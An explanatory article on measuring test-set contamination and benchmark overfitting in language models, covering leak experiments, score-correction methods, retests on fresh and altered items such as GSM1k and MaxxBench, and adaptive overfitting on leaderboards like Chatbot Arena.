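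The subtraction is necessary because fine-tuning also changes a model's general ability. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by 15 points on the leaked questions but lost 9 points on the others, so the estimated effect was 24 points.

On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, although the uncertainty is large (50% to 113%). In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording removed the entire gain. The GSM8K models were larger, already had some mathematical ability and saw the questions during fine-tuning, but neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

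The averages also combine actual gains on leaked questions with avoided losses. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the other questions, so much of its 46-point average effect came from the leaked questions not declining with the rest. A developer who wants to know how much a leak raised a published score would need to separate the gains from the avoided losses.

### Comparing two complementary models

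A leak may appear to have a large effect because the leaked questions were easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by testing every question on one model that saw its answer and one that did not. Its 2,048 programming tasks have four options each. The right option depends on an arbitrary link between a code and a value, so a model cannot work it out from the task.

For each type of task, Singh divided the links into two halves and trained two adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Adapter A learned one half and adapter B the other. The effect is then

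average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that learned the link − accuracy with the other adapter).

| Model and type of task | Without the link | With the link | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
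| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Effects are in percentage points. Without the link, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. They scored higher with the link, which is strong evidence that exposure caused the improvement. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain.

The size of the effect is a poor guide to how much ordinary leaks raise scores. Each adapter was trained on every link in its half 64 times, but Singh used adapter scales of only 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened the adapters' influence on the answers. Different settings could have produced larger or smaller gains. The tasks are also more like recalling birthdays than doing sums, because an unexposed model has no way to find the answer. On a test that models can partly solve without exposure, exposure has less room to raise the score.

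### Correcting a score by spiking the training data

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers prepare for contamination before training by adding some test questions to the training data at known rates and keeping others out. The developer can then check how well a measure of familiarity, such as loss, distinguishes the two groups, and use that measure to estimate which other questions leaked.

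For each question i, let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the estimated probability that the question leaked, and qᵢ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. The estimate of qᵢ comes from another model's confidence in the right answer, adjusted using questions known to be clean. There are four ways to estimate the score:

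- no correction: the average of yᵢ
- dropping leaked questions: the average of yᵢ, with each question weighted in proportion to 1 − cᵢ
- prediction: the average of qᵢ
- combination: the average of cᵢqᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ.

Suppose a model scores 72% on 100 questions, correctly answering 42 of the 70 clean questions and all 30 leaked ones. Another model's results suggest that the first model would have answered only 15 of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. Dropping the leaked questions gives 42/70 = 60%, which is still too high because the leaked questions were harder than the rest. Adding the estimated 15 correct answers to the 42 gives (42 + 15)/100 = 57%.

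Wei and colleagues tested these methods with the Hubble models, a pair of 8-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether their training data included planted test questions. The clean model's score served as the right answer. In each simulated test of 500 MMLU questions, 30% had leaked. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, easy questions leaked | 64 or 256 copies, hard questions leaked |
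|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Dropping leaked questions | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Prediction | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combination | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combination works very well when questions leak at random, but it makes the estimate worse if mostly easy questions leaked, because the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway. If mostly hard questions leaked, even the best method is wrong by more than 10 points. A developer therefore needs some idea of which questions leaked before relying on the corrected score.

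Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the familiarity measure, but predicting what the model would have answered without the leak took several hundred. Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as test questions as planted examples for calibration. The simulation covered only exact copies, so the method may be less accurate for paraphrases.

### Why restoring the average is not enough

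Some researchers try to undo contamination while the model is answering, for example by making it less likely to follow a memorised solution. They usually judge success by whether the average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, show that this can be misleading. Let r(q) be the probability that a model answers question q correctly. Then

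average gap = |average of r(q) for the treated model − average of r(q) for the clean model|

per-question gap = average of |r(q) for the treated model − r(q) for the clean model|.

Suppose a test has two questions. The clean model solves them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the treated model with 0.8 and 0.2. Both models average 0.5, so the gap between their averages is zero, but their probabilities differ by 0.6 on each question. The treatment has left too much memorised knowledge on the first question and suppressed real ability on the second.

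Hou and colleagues found the same problem in a version of Llama-2 that they had trained on half of the GSM8K test questions. A method called LNE-blocking reduced the average gap from 0.3192 to 0.0235. But when they grouped questions by how often the clean model solved them, averaged the per-question gaps within each group and weighted the groups equally, the gap fell only from 0.3261 to 0.2932.

The grouping accounts for part of this poor result. Without it, LNE-blocking cut the per-question gap from 0.379 to 0.188, so it did restore many answers. Hou and colleagues use groups because the clean model never solved nearly a quarter of the questions, so without groups, making the model fail every question would give a fairly good gap of 0.219. Even perfect restoration would leave some measured gap, since two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by 0.041 per question on average.

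In the same experiments, training Llama-2 on paraphrases of the questions, a form of soft contamination, produced a grouped gap of 0.255 on the originals, compared with 0.326 after training on exact copies. Paraphrases can therefore change test results almost as much as the questions themselves, although the measure counts falls in accuracy as well as rises.

### What an outsider can measure

The methods differ greatly in the access they require:

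| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual memorisation | Training many models with and without the item |
| Prior-aware metric | Token probabilities and a sample of the training text |
| LeakScale | Fine-tuning the model |
| Spiking | The developer's cooperation before training |
| Per-question gap | A clean version of the same model |
| Sensitivity to changed prompts | Prompts and answers |
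| CleanScore | Prompts and answers |

Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, but LeakScale would then measure the effect of the new exposure, not of what the model saw earlier. An outsider who can only send prompts has to compare the model's scores on different versions of the questions instead.

For such a comparison, Opoku and Banahene write two private paraphrases of each benchmark question, keeping the numbers and the answer. Paraphrases can be harder than the originals for reasons unrelated to memory, so they also write new questions that have never been public and paraphrase those in the same way. The estimate is

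visible effect of exposure = gap on benchmark questions − gap on private questions.

If a model scores 80% on the originals and 72% on their paraphrases, the benchmark gap is 8 points. If it scores 75% on the private questions and 72% on their paraphrases, 3 of those points probably come from the paraphrasing, which leaves 5. The calculation assumes that paraphrasing has about the same effect on both sets. Opoku and Banahene allow for a difference of 2 points.

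Audits of five open models showed no clear effect, using 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC, a multiple-choice science test. But the rule for declaring an effect was very strict. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, it detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 private ones, the detection rate for GSM8K rose to 58%.

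Exposure can also improve the answers to paraphrases, and adding more questions would not solve this problem. In the fine-tuning experiment, the comparison would have shown only about 6 of the 25 points gained. One of the four models, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the paraphrases, so the comparison would have given no sign of a leak. For multiple-choice tests, rewording the options is important too. When Opoku and Banahene trained the same model on ARC questions with their correct answers, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the originals and by 51 on versions with a reworded question but the same options. When they also reworded the options, the gain was 24 points.

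## Retesting on new and altered items

A model that remembers the answer to a test question can still use it when an evaluator rewords the question, because the answer stays the same. To remove this advantage, the evaluator can retest the model on fresh items, which are questions written after the model's training or kept out of its training data, or on altered items, which are known questions changed so that the remembered answer is wrong.

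*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version adds that the price falls to $0.30 a minute once the call passes 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A model that still answers $31 has either recalled the old answer or failed to use the new sentence.

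A lower score on the new questions does not by itself prove overfitting. The questions may be harder, or their answer key may contain mistakes.

### The steps of a retest

1. Choose the old items without looking at the model's results on them.
2. Write fresh items to the specification of the old test, or alter the old items.
3. Check that every new item has a correct answer key and that a solver can reach the answer. For altered items, also check that the old answer now fails.
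4. Match the difficulty of the old and new items as closely as possible.
5. Run both sets under the same settings.
6. Calculate the drop in the score and its uncertainty.
7. Compare the drop with that of models or people who cannot have memorised the old items.

The first step prevents a false drop in the score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. If the evaluator alters only the 80 or so tasks that the model passed, its score on those tasks will fall from 100% to about 80% even if the changes make them no harder.

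For the third step, *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark that changes programming tasks while an agent works on them, has two useful rules. A change must be relevant, meaning a solution that ignores it can fail, and recoverable, meaning at least one valid way to complete the task remains. For programming tasks, the evaluator can check both by running the new tests, which the old reference solution should fail and a new one should pass.

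Faulty tests can lower a model's score on altered tasks even when it solves them as well as the originals. Datacurve, a company that makes programming benchmarks, audited the tests in the popular benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. Suppose a model correctly solves 80% of the tasks in both versions of a benchmark. If the original tests wrongly reject 5% of correct solutions and the new ones reject 20%, its score will fall from 76% to 64%.

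### Fresh questions for an old test

GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, had been public for about three years when the company Scale AI paid people to write a new version, called GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. To get a problem with a certain number of steps, they showed a writer three GSM8K problems with about that many steps and asked for an original one. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

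Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. Larger numbers can make a problem harder for a language model, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers similar in magnitude to those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 problems.

They then checked the difficulty in three ways:

- **Telling the tests apart.** People looked at four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
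- **Human solvers.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- **Older models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which learned from data collected before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests.

None of these checks is very precise. The number of problems solved varied by about one from person to person. If we treat the two rounds as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer problems solved on GSM1k to 1 more. GSM1k could therefore be slightly harder for people, although they solved slightly more of its problems on average. The two older models are so weak at mathematics that a difference in difficulty would barely change their scores.

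Zhang and colleagues ran both tests themselves instead of relying on published GSM8K scores. Every model received the same type of prompt, with five worked examples, and the same program marked the answers. They also raised the answer limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models were reaching it before they finished. With the lower limit, questions that needed longer answers would have looked harder.

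Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 percentage points, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and some of Anthropic's did better on GSM1k.

Even the models whose scores dropped had learned something general. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems. A model whose score did not drop may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed GSM8K from the training data of its largest model alone. They suggest that strong models learn to solve such problems well enough that having seen the old ones makes little difference. A retest on new questions therefore measures how much a score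 depends on the old questions, but is a poor way to tell whether the model has seen them.

### Changing the numbers or the rules

Mirzadeh and colleagues instead altered existing questions, turning 100 from GSM8K into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. The templates included conditions to ensure, for example, that the answer remained a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 models. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

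Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their score range on the new versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B and larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, as one would expect if the models had memorised answers, because a remembered answer is still right when "Sophie" becomes "Anna".

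Models would also score higher on the original questions if the new numbers were harder to work with. To guard against this, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original range and checked that the models' arithmetic remained accurate in the slightly wider range they used. Harder arithmetic is therefore less likely to explain a large drop, but a small drop could still occur if the original questions had unusually convenient numbers. All 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so the 21 models that scored higher on them are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

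The spread in scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat as a sign of fragile reasoning is roughly what chance would produce in any model that makes mistakes. The best and worst of the 50 test scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap would be smaller if some templates were always easy and others always hard.

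They also made the questions longer. In the longest version of the phone question, a bill of more than $10 gets a 25% discount, which reduces the cost to $18. Every model's accuracy fell with each added clause. These versions are harder by design, so the results show how well the models handle complexity and can't be used to estimate overfitting.

The best-known part of the study adds a clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, did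 not generally restore their accuracy.

One objection is that school problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a reader may assume that the small kiwis don't count. Scores from human solvers would show how much of the drop comes from misleading wording, but Mirzadeh and colleagues compared only models. The test also doesn't catch a memorised answer, because a model that ignored the new clause would be right. It measures how easily irrelevant details distract a model, which matters in practice but is a different weakness from overfitting to GSM8K.

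Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had gone further in 2023 by changing the rules of familiar tasks. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes these "counterfactual" tasks, which included arithmetic in unusual number bases, chess with some pieces starting on different squares, and fingering for musical chords. For example, 47 + 35 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine. Models such as GPT-4 did well on the standard versions and much worse on the altered ones. They did no better than guessing when deciding whether moves were legal in the altered chess game.

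Those models did no better than guessing at chess, which is strong evidence that they had not learned to apply the rules to any given starting position. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because people would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, which needs an extra rule that most have never practised. MIT points out that people could still work out the altered tasks given enough time. A drop in performance therefore shows that a skill depends on familiar conditions, but not that the model had memorised its answers in base 10, since no model could memorise all possible sums.

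Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The evidence did not support such a general conclusion even then, since GPT-4o's accuracy hardly dropped when the names and numbers changed, and the strongest models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Such results also go out of date with each new generation of models. To find out whether a current model overfits, an evaluator needs to retest it on tasks that are still difficult for it.

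### Calculating the paired difference

With altered items, the evaluator can compare the model's results on two versions of the same task. For task i, let

dᵢ = share of attempts passed on the original − share of attempts passed on the altered version.

The drop is the average of dᵢ over n tasks. If s is the standard deviation of dᵢ, then an approximate 95% confidence interval is

drop ± 1.96 × s/√n.

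Suppose a model makes one attempt at each version of 89 tasks, with these results:

| | Passes the altered version | Fails the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 56 | 17 |
| Fails the original | 4 | 12 |

The model passes 73 of the 89 original tasks (82.0%) and 60 of the altered versions (67.4%), a drop of 14.6 points. The difference dᵢ is 1 for 17 tasks, −1 for four and 0 for the other 68, which gives s ≈ 0.47. The margin is 1.96 × 0.47/√89 ≈ 9.7 points, so the interval is about 5 to 24 points.

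Without pairing, the evaluator would have to treat the two sets of tasks as unrelated, and the margin would be 12.6 points because one set might by chance contain more hard tasks than the other. Pairing removes this source of error, since a task that is very easy or very hard in both versions adds nothing to the difference. To get the same precision without pairing, the evaluator would need about 150 tasks in each set instead of 89.

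New items can't be paired with items in the old test, so they need larger samples than altered items do. With 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,205 from GSM1k, the 95% interval for Yi-6B-Chat's 8-point drop still runs from about 4 to 12 points.

If the model makes several attempts at each task, the evaluator should average each task's attempts before calculating s across the tasks. Extra attempts reduce the noise in each task's result but do not add tasks to the sample. Counting every attempt as a separate observation would usually make the interval too narrow.

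### MaxxBench and altered programming tasks

A recent retest concerns DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark for agents that write software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, describes it as 113 original tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. The task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so the solutions did not enter public code that way. A hand-written program checks how each solution behaves, so an agent does not have to match a particular solution. The tasks are large, with reference solutions that average 668 lines of code, according to Datacurve.

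DeepSWE's tasks were therefore new to models that already existed when it appeared in spring 2026. VentureBeat's launch coverage noted that Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that some models had inflated scores on easier, possibly contaminated benchmarks. But DeepSWE's tasks are much longer than SWE-Bench Pro's, which average only 120 lines of code. A weak model could fail all of them because of their length alone, so the comparison does not settle whether contamination played a part.

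By October, DeepSWE was itself an old test. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lower-case file names, and updating the reference solutions and tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models released after DeepSWE. They ran both versions with the same software, making four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

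They did not publish the results for individual tasks, so we can only estimate the intervals. The variance of the task scores is greatest if all attempts at a task have the same outcome, and is then p(1 − p) for a model with an average score of p. If r is the correlation between the scores on the two versions, and v₁ and v₂ are the two variances, the variance of dᵢ is v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂). The table gives the intervals without pairing (r = 0) and with a plausible correlation of 0.5:

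| Model | Original | Altered | Drop | Interval with r = 0 | Interval with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 0 to 27 | 4 to 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 3 to 28 | 7 to 25 |

The intervals are probably too wide, because attempts at the same task can have different outcomes. Both models very likely do worse on the altered tasks, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The 2.5-point difference between the drops is far too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro overfits more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

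Qin and colleagues suggest that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the altered tasks is 81% of its original score, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's is 82%. Overfitting could explain these drops, but a simpler possible explanation is that each change introduced a new requirement, which an agent overlooked about one time in five. Both models' scores would then fall by about this much even if neither had memorised anything.

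Running the failed solutions against the original tests could help to decide between these explanations. A solution that passes the old tests but fails the new ones has solved the old task, while one that fails both has a more general problem. The model might still have solved the old task because it read the new one carelessly. The evidence for memory is stronger if the solution also contains details found only in the old reference solution, or if the model sticks to an old rule after reading an instruction that contradicts it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the tests of its hidden grading rules.

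### Separating overfitting from added difficulty

To estimate how much harder the new items are, the evaluator can give both versions to reference models that cannot have seen the old ones. Then

excess drop = suspect model's drop − reference models' drop.

Suppose a suspect model falls from 84% to 68%, and a reference model falls from 82% to 74%. The added difficulty accounts for about 8 of the suspect model's 16 points, and the other 8 may come from overfitting.

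Suitable reference models already exist for MaxxBench. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE when the benchmark launched, and the original version of GPT-5.5 cannot have trained on tasks that were not yet public. If GPT-5.5 also lost about 14 points on MaxxBench, that would probably mean the altered tasks are just harder. If it lost only 3 points, there would be a good case that the newer models had overfitted.

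The reference model should have a score close to the suspect model's on the original test, because the same increase in difficulty can lower a weaker model's score by more points than a strong one's. Suppose the changes halve the odds of success, the ratio of passes to failures. A model that passes 95% of the original tasks has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 9.5 to 1, and its score drops by 4.5 points to 90.5%. For a model that passes 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and its score drops by 17 points to 43%. The weaker model would seem to overfit far more, although the changes halved the odds for both. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues compared models with others that had similar scores on GSM8K.

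Human solvers are also good reference subjects because the evaluator can be sure they have not memorised the test. But people and models find different things difficult. For example, counting the letters in a word is trivial for a person but used to be hard for many models. Older models of similar ability are therefore a better guide to how hard the new items are for a model, though a comparison with people can still reveal items that contain mistakes or confusing wording.

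If the scores of the suspect model and the reference models drop by the same amount, the evaluator learns little, because there are three possible explanations. The new items may be harder for every model. All the models may have overfitted to the same degree, which is plausible if the reference models were trained on similar data and the old test was already public. Or the two effects may happen to balance, for example if the reference models found the changes harder and the suspect model relied more on memory. The scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by nearly the same amount, and all three explanations remain open because both models appeared after DeepSWE.

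Finding no drop in either of two models is not much more informative. The new items could be easier, which would hide some overfitting. If GSM1k is 2 points easier than GSM8K, a model that scores the same on both has in effect lost 2 points. A model that can solve nearly all the problems without having seen them also has little room to drop. Baidu's ERNIE model, for instance, also did well on the GSM8K questions with no detected leak.

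The excess drop is also less certain than either of the two drops used to calculate it. If each has a margin of 9 points and their errors are independent, the margin for the excess drop is √(9² + 9²) ≈ 13 points, so an excess of 8 points on 89 tasks could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take about 400 tasks. Errors that affect both models in the same way cancel out, so the real margin may be smaller. The evaluator can check this by calculating the excess for each task and applying the formula for the paired difference.

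### Where fresh items come from and what they cost

| Source | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions by human writers | Writing, solving and checking each question | Outsiders cannot inspect them |
| Newly published questions | Continuous collection | Difficulty changes over time, and the content may be old |
| Variants generated from templates | Building and checking the templates | All the questions have the same few structures |
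| Tasks altered by hand | A new solution and new tests for each task | Changes can add difficulty |
| Newly published text | Computing time | Measures prediction instead of correct answers |

Good private questions are expensive. Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check GSM1k, or roughly $150 per question in the final set. Expert questions can cost more. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduces Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting to them. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per public question, and also needed reviewers with graduate degrees.

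The organisers kept only questions that several leading models had failed, so those models' low scores are partly a result of the selection. A private set can be compared fairly with the public one only if its questions went through the same filter. Otherwise the private questions might be easier and hide a drop in scores.

A private test can also leak, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies would not normally train on such data, but they set aside a few extra questions in case GSM1k leaked this way. They also promised to publish the test by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Repeated use can make a test less reliable even if nobody sees the questions, as the next section explains.

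Newly published questions take less work to obtain, because other people have already written them. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly collect recent questions and programming problems. The evaluator can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training ended, but the questions are not paired and the two groups may differ in difficulty. If a programming contest became harder in the spring, every model's score would drop. Models with a later training cut-off can again serve as a reference, because both groups of questions were published before their training ended.

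Templates can produce any number of questions with almost no extra effort. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that new numbers in an old question cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A developer could also train a model on variants of a published template. The model would then do well on further variants without being any better at other problems.

The last approach needs no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well a model predicts newly published text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. If a model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next, a program can use these probabilities to store the text in fewer bits. The score is the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original:

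compression rate = 100 × (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (8 × number of bytes).

For example, a 4,000-byte article takes up 32,000 bits. If it has 1,000 tokens and the model encodes each in an average of 1.92 bits, the total is 1,920 bits and the compression rate is 6%. That average corresponds to a probability of about 26% for each correct token. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

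Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 texts collected in July 2026, with 500 in each of 14 categories. Among the 25 models in their main results, the average compression rate ranged from 6.00% for Gemma-4-31B to 9.88% for a model with half a billion parameters. Gemma-4-31B compressed C++ code to 3.16% of its size but English fiction to only 9.17%, so scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same texts.

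The method suits base models, which often follow instructions badly, and it needs no answer key, but it does require access to token probabilities. Lower compression rates were strongly associated with higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This supports the idea that the measure reflects something useful, although some models may have seen MMLU questions in training.

Like new benchmarks, new text can contain old material, such as a famous speech quoted in a news article. A model can also compress text well and still hallucinate often. For example, it can predict every word of "The chemist was born on 9 June" except the date and still compress the sentence well, but a user who asks for the chemist's birthday needs the date.

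## Finding overfitting when no test answers have leaked

A model can do worse on new items, as two models did on MaxxBench, even if its training data contained no test answers. Its developers may have picked it from many versions because it scored best on the old test, or trained it heavily on the kind of task the test uses. A model that writes code can also fit its program to the tests it can see. In each case, the score can rise faster than the model's general ability.

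### Picking the best of many versions

If developers keep choosing or adjusting models by their scores on one test, the models come to suit that test. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and part of it is luck. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 75% of all tasks of a certain kind. On a test of 500 such tasks, chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/500) ≈ 1.9 points. The best of the ten scores averages about 78%, so a developer who publishes it overstates the model's ability by about 3 points on average.

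For equally able versions,

average inflation of the best score ≈ c × standard deviation × √(1 − r),

where c depends on the number of versions and r is the correlation between their results on the same tasks. Similar versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together and leaves less room for one to win by luck.

| Versions | c | Inflation with r = 0 | Inflation with r = 0.5 |
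|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |

A larger test reduces the inflation, but slowly. For ten independent versions, cutting it from 3 points to 1 would take about 4,400 tasks instead of 500.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks and measured how far the winner on each subset scored above its own result on the full test. They then scaled the average gap down to estimate the inflation on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. Each of the two came first in only about 30% of the subsets, compared with 26% for the model in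 third place.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Those seven records were not necessarily due to luck, because the previous record was probably inflated too. But the correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard, so if a developer privately tried 50 versions and submitted the best, it doesn't account for the other 49.

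The developer can avoid this by choosing a version on one hidden set of tasks and reporting its score on a second. In the example above, the winner would score about 78% on the first set and, on average, 75% on the second. The second set stays reliable only while nobody uses its results to choose the next version. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for developers who tune prompts. They fix a shortlist, then repeatedly split the test items into one part for choosing and another for measuring. In the paper's experiments, reporting the score used to pick the winner could overstate its performance enough to change which system a developer would deploy.

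### The rebuilt image tests of 2019

Before language models became prominent, researchers worried about adaptive overfitting in image recognition, where they had used the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

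Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divided such a drop into three parts:

drop = effect of adapting to the old test + difference in difficulty + sampling error.

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. The study compared models from different years to separate the other two parts. The later models came after many more rounds of tuning on the old images, so adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy.

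Surprisingly, the rankings hardly changed, and the best models usually lost less accuracy than the others. The top CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. Each extra point on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Years of competition on the same images had therefore produced real improvements.

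The new images were probably harder. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recorded how many of the people checking each image agreed it showed the intended object. When they chose the images with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they chose images to match the original test's level of agreement, it was 12 points lower. All the images had correct labels, so a small change in how people select test items can affect accuracy more than years of tuning.

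The results do not rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Tuning might have lowered all the models' scores by about the same number of points, which would leave their order unchanged. Harder images also tend to lower strong models' scores less than weak models' scores, which could hide some overfitting in the later models. Recht and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too similar for tuning to overfit the test much, or that researchers in effect limited how much they learned from it. The Ladder, a method Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competitions, deliberately imposes such a limit by reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

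### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Since users keep writing new prompts, a model cannot simply memorise the test, but its developers can still try several versions and choose the one that scores best.

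*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions.

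They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap. But choosing the highest of several uncertain scores tends to pick one that is too high by chance. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11. If a company tested equally able versions with that precision, the best of three would score about 9 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

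The operators estimated the inflation at only about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they also objected that the original simulation mixed up the effects of quality differences and luck. If versions differ in quality, testing can help a company find a better one, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck makes the score misleading.

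Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model was tuned to what Arena voters like. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reported in Willison, 2025). Such a model could keep its high score after any number of new votes without being better at other work.

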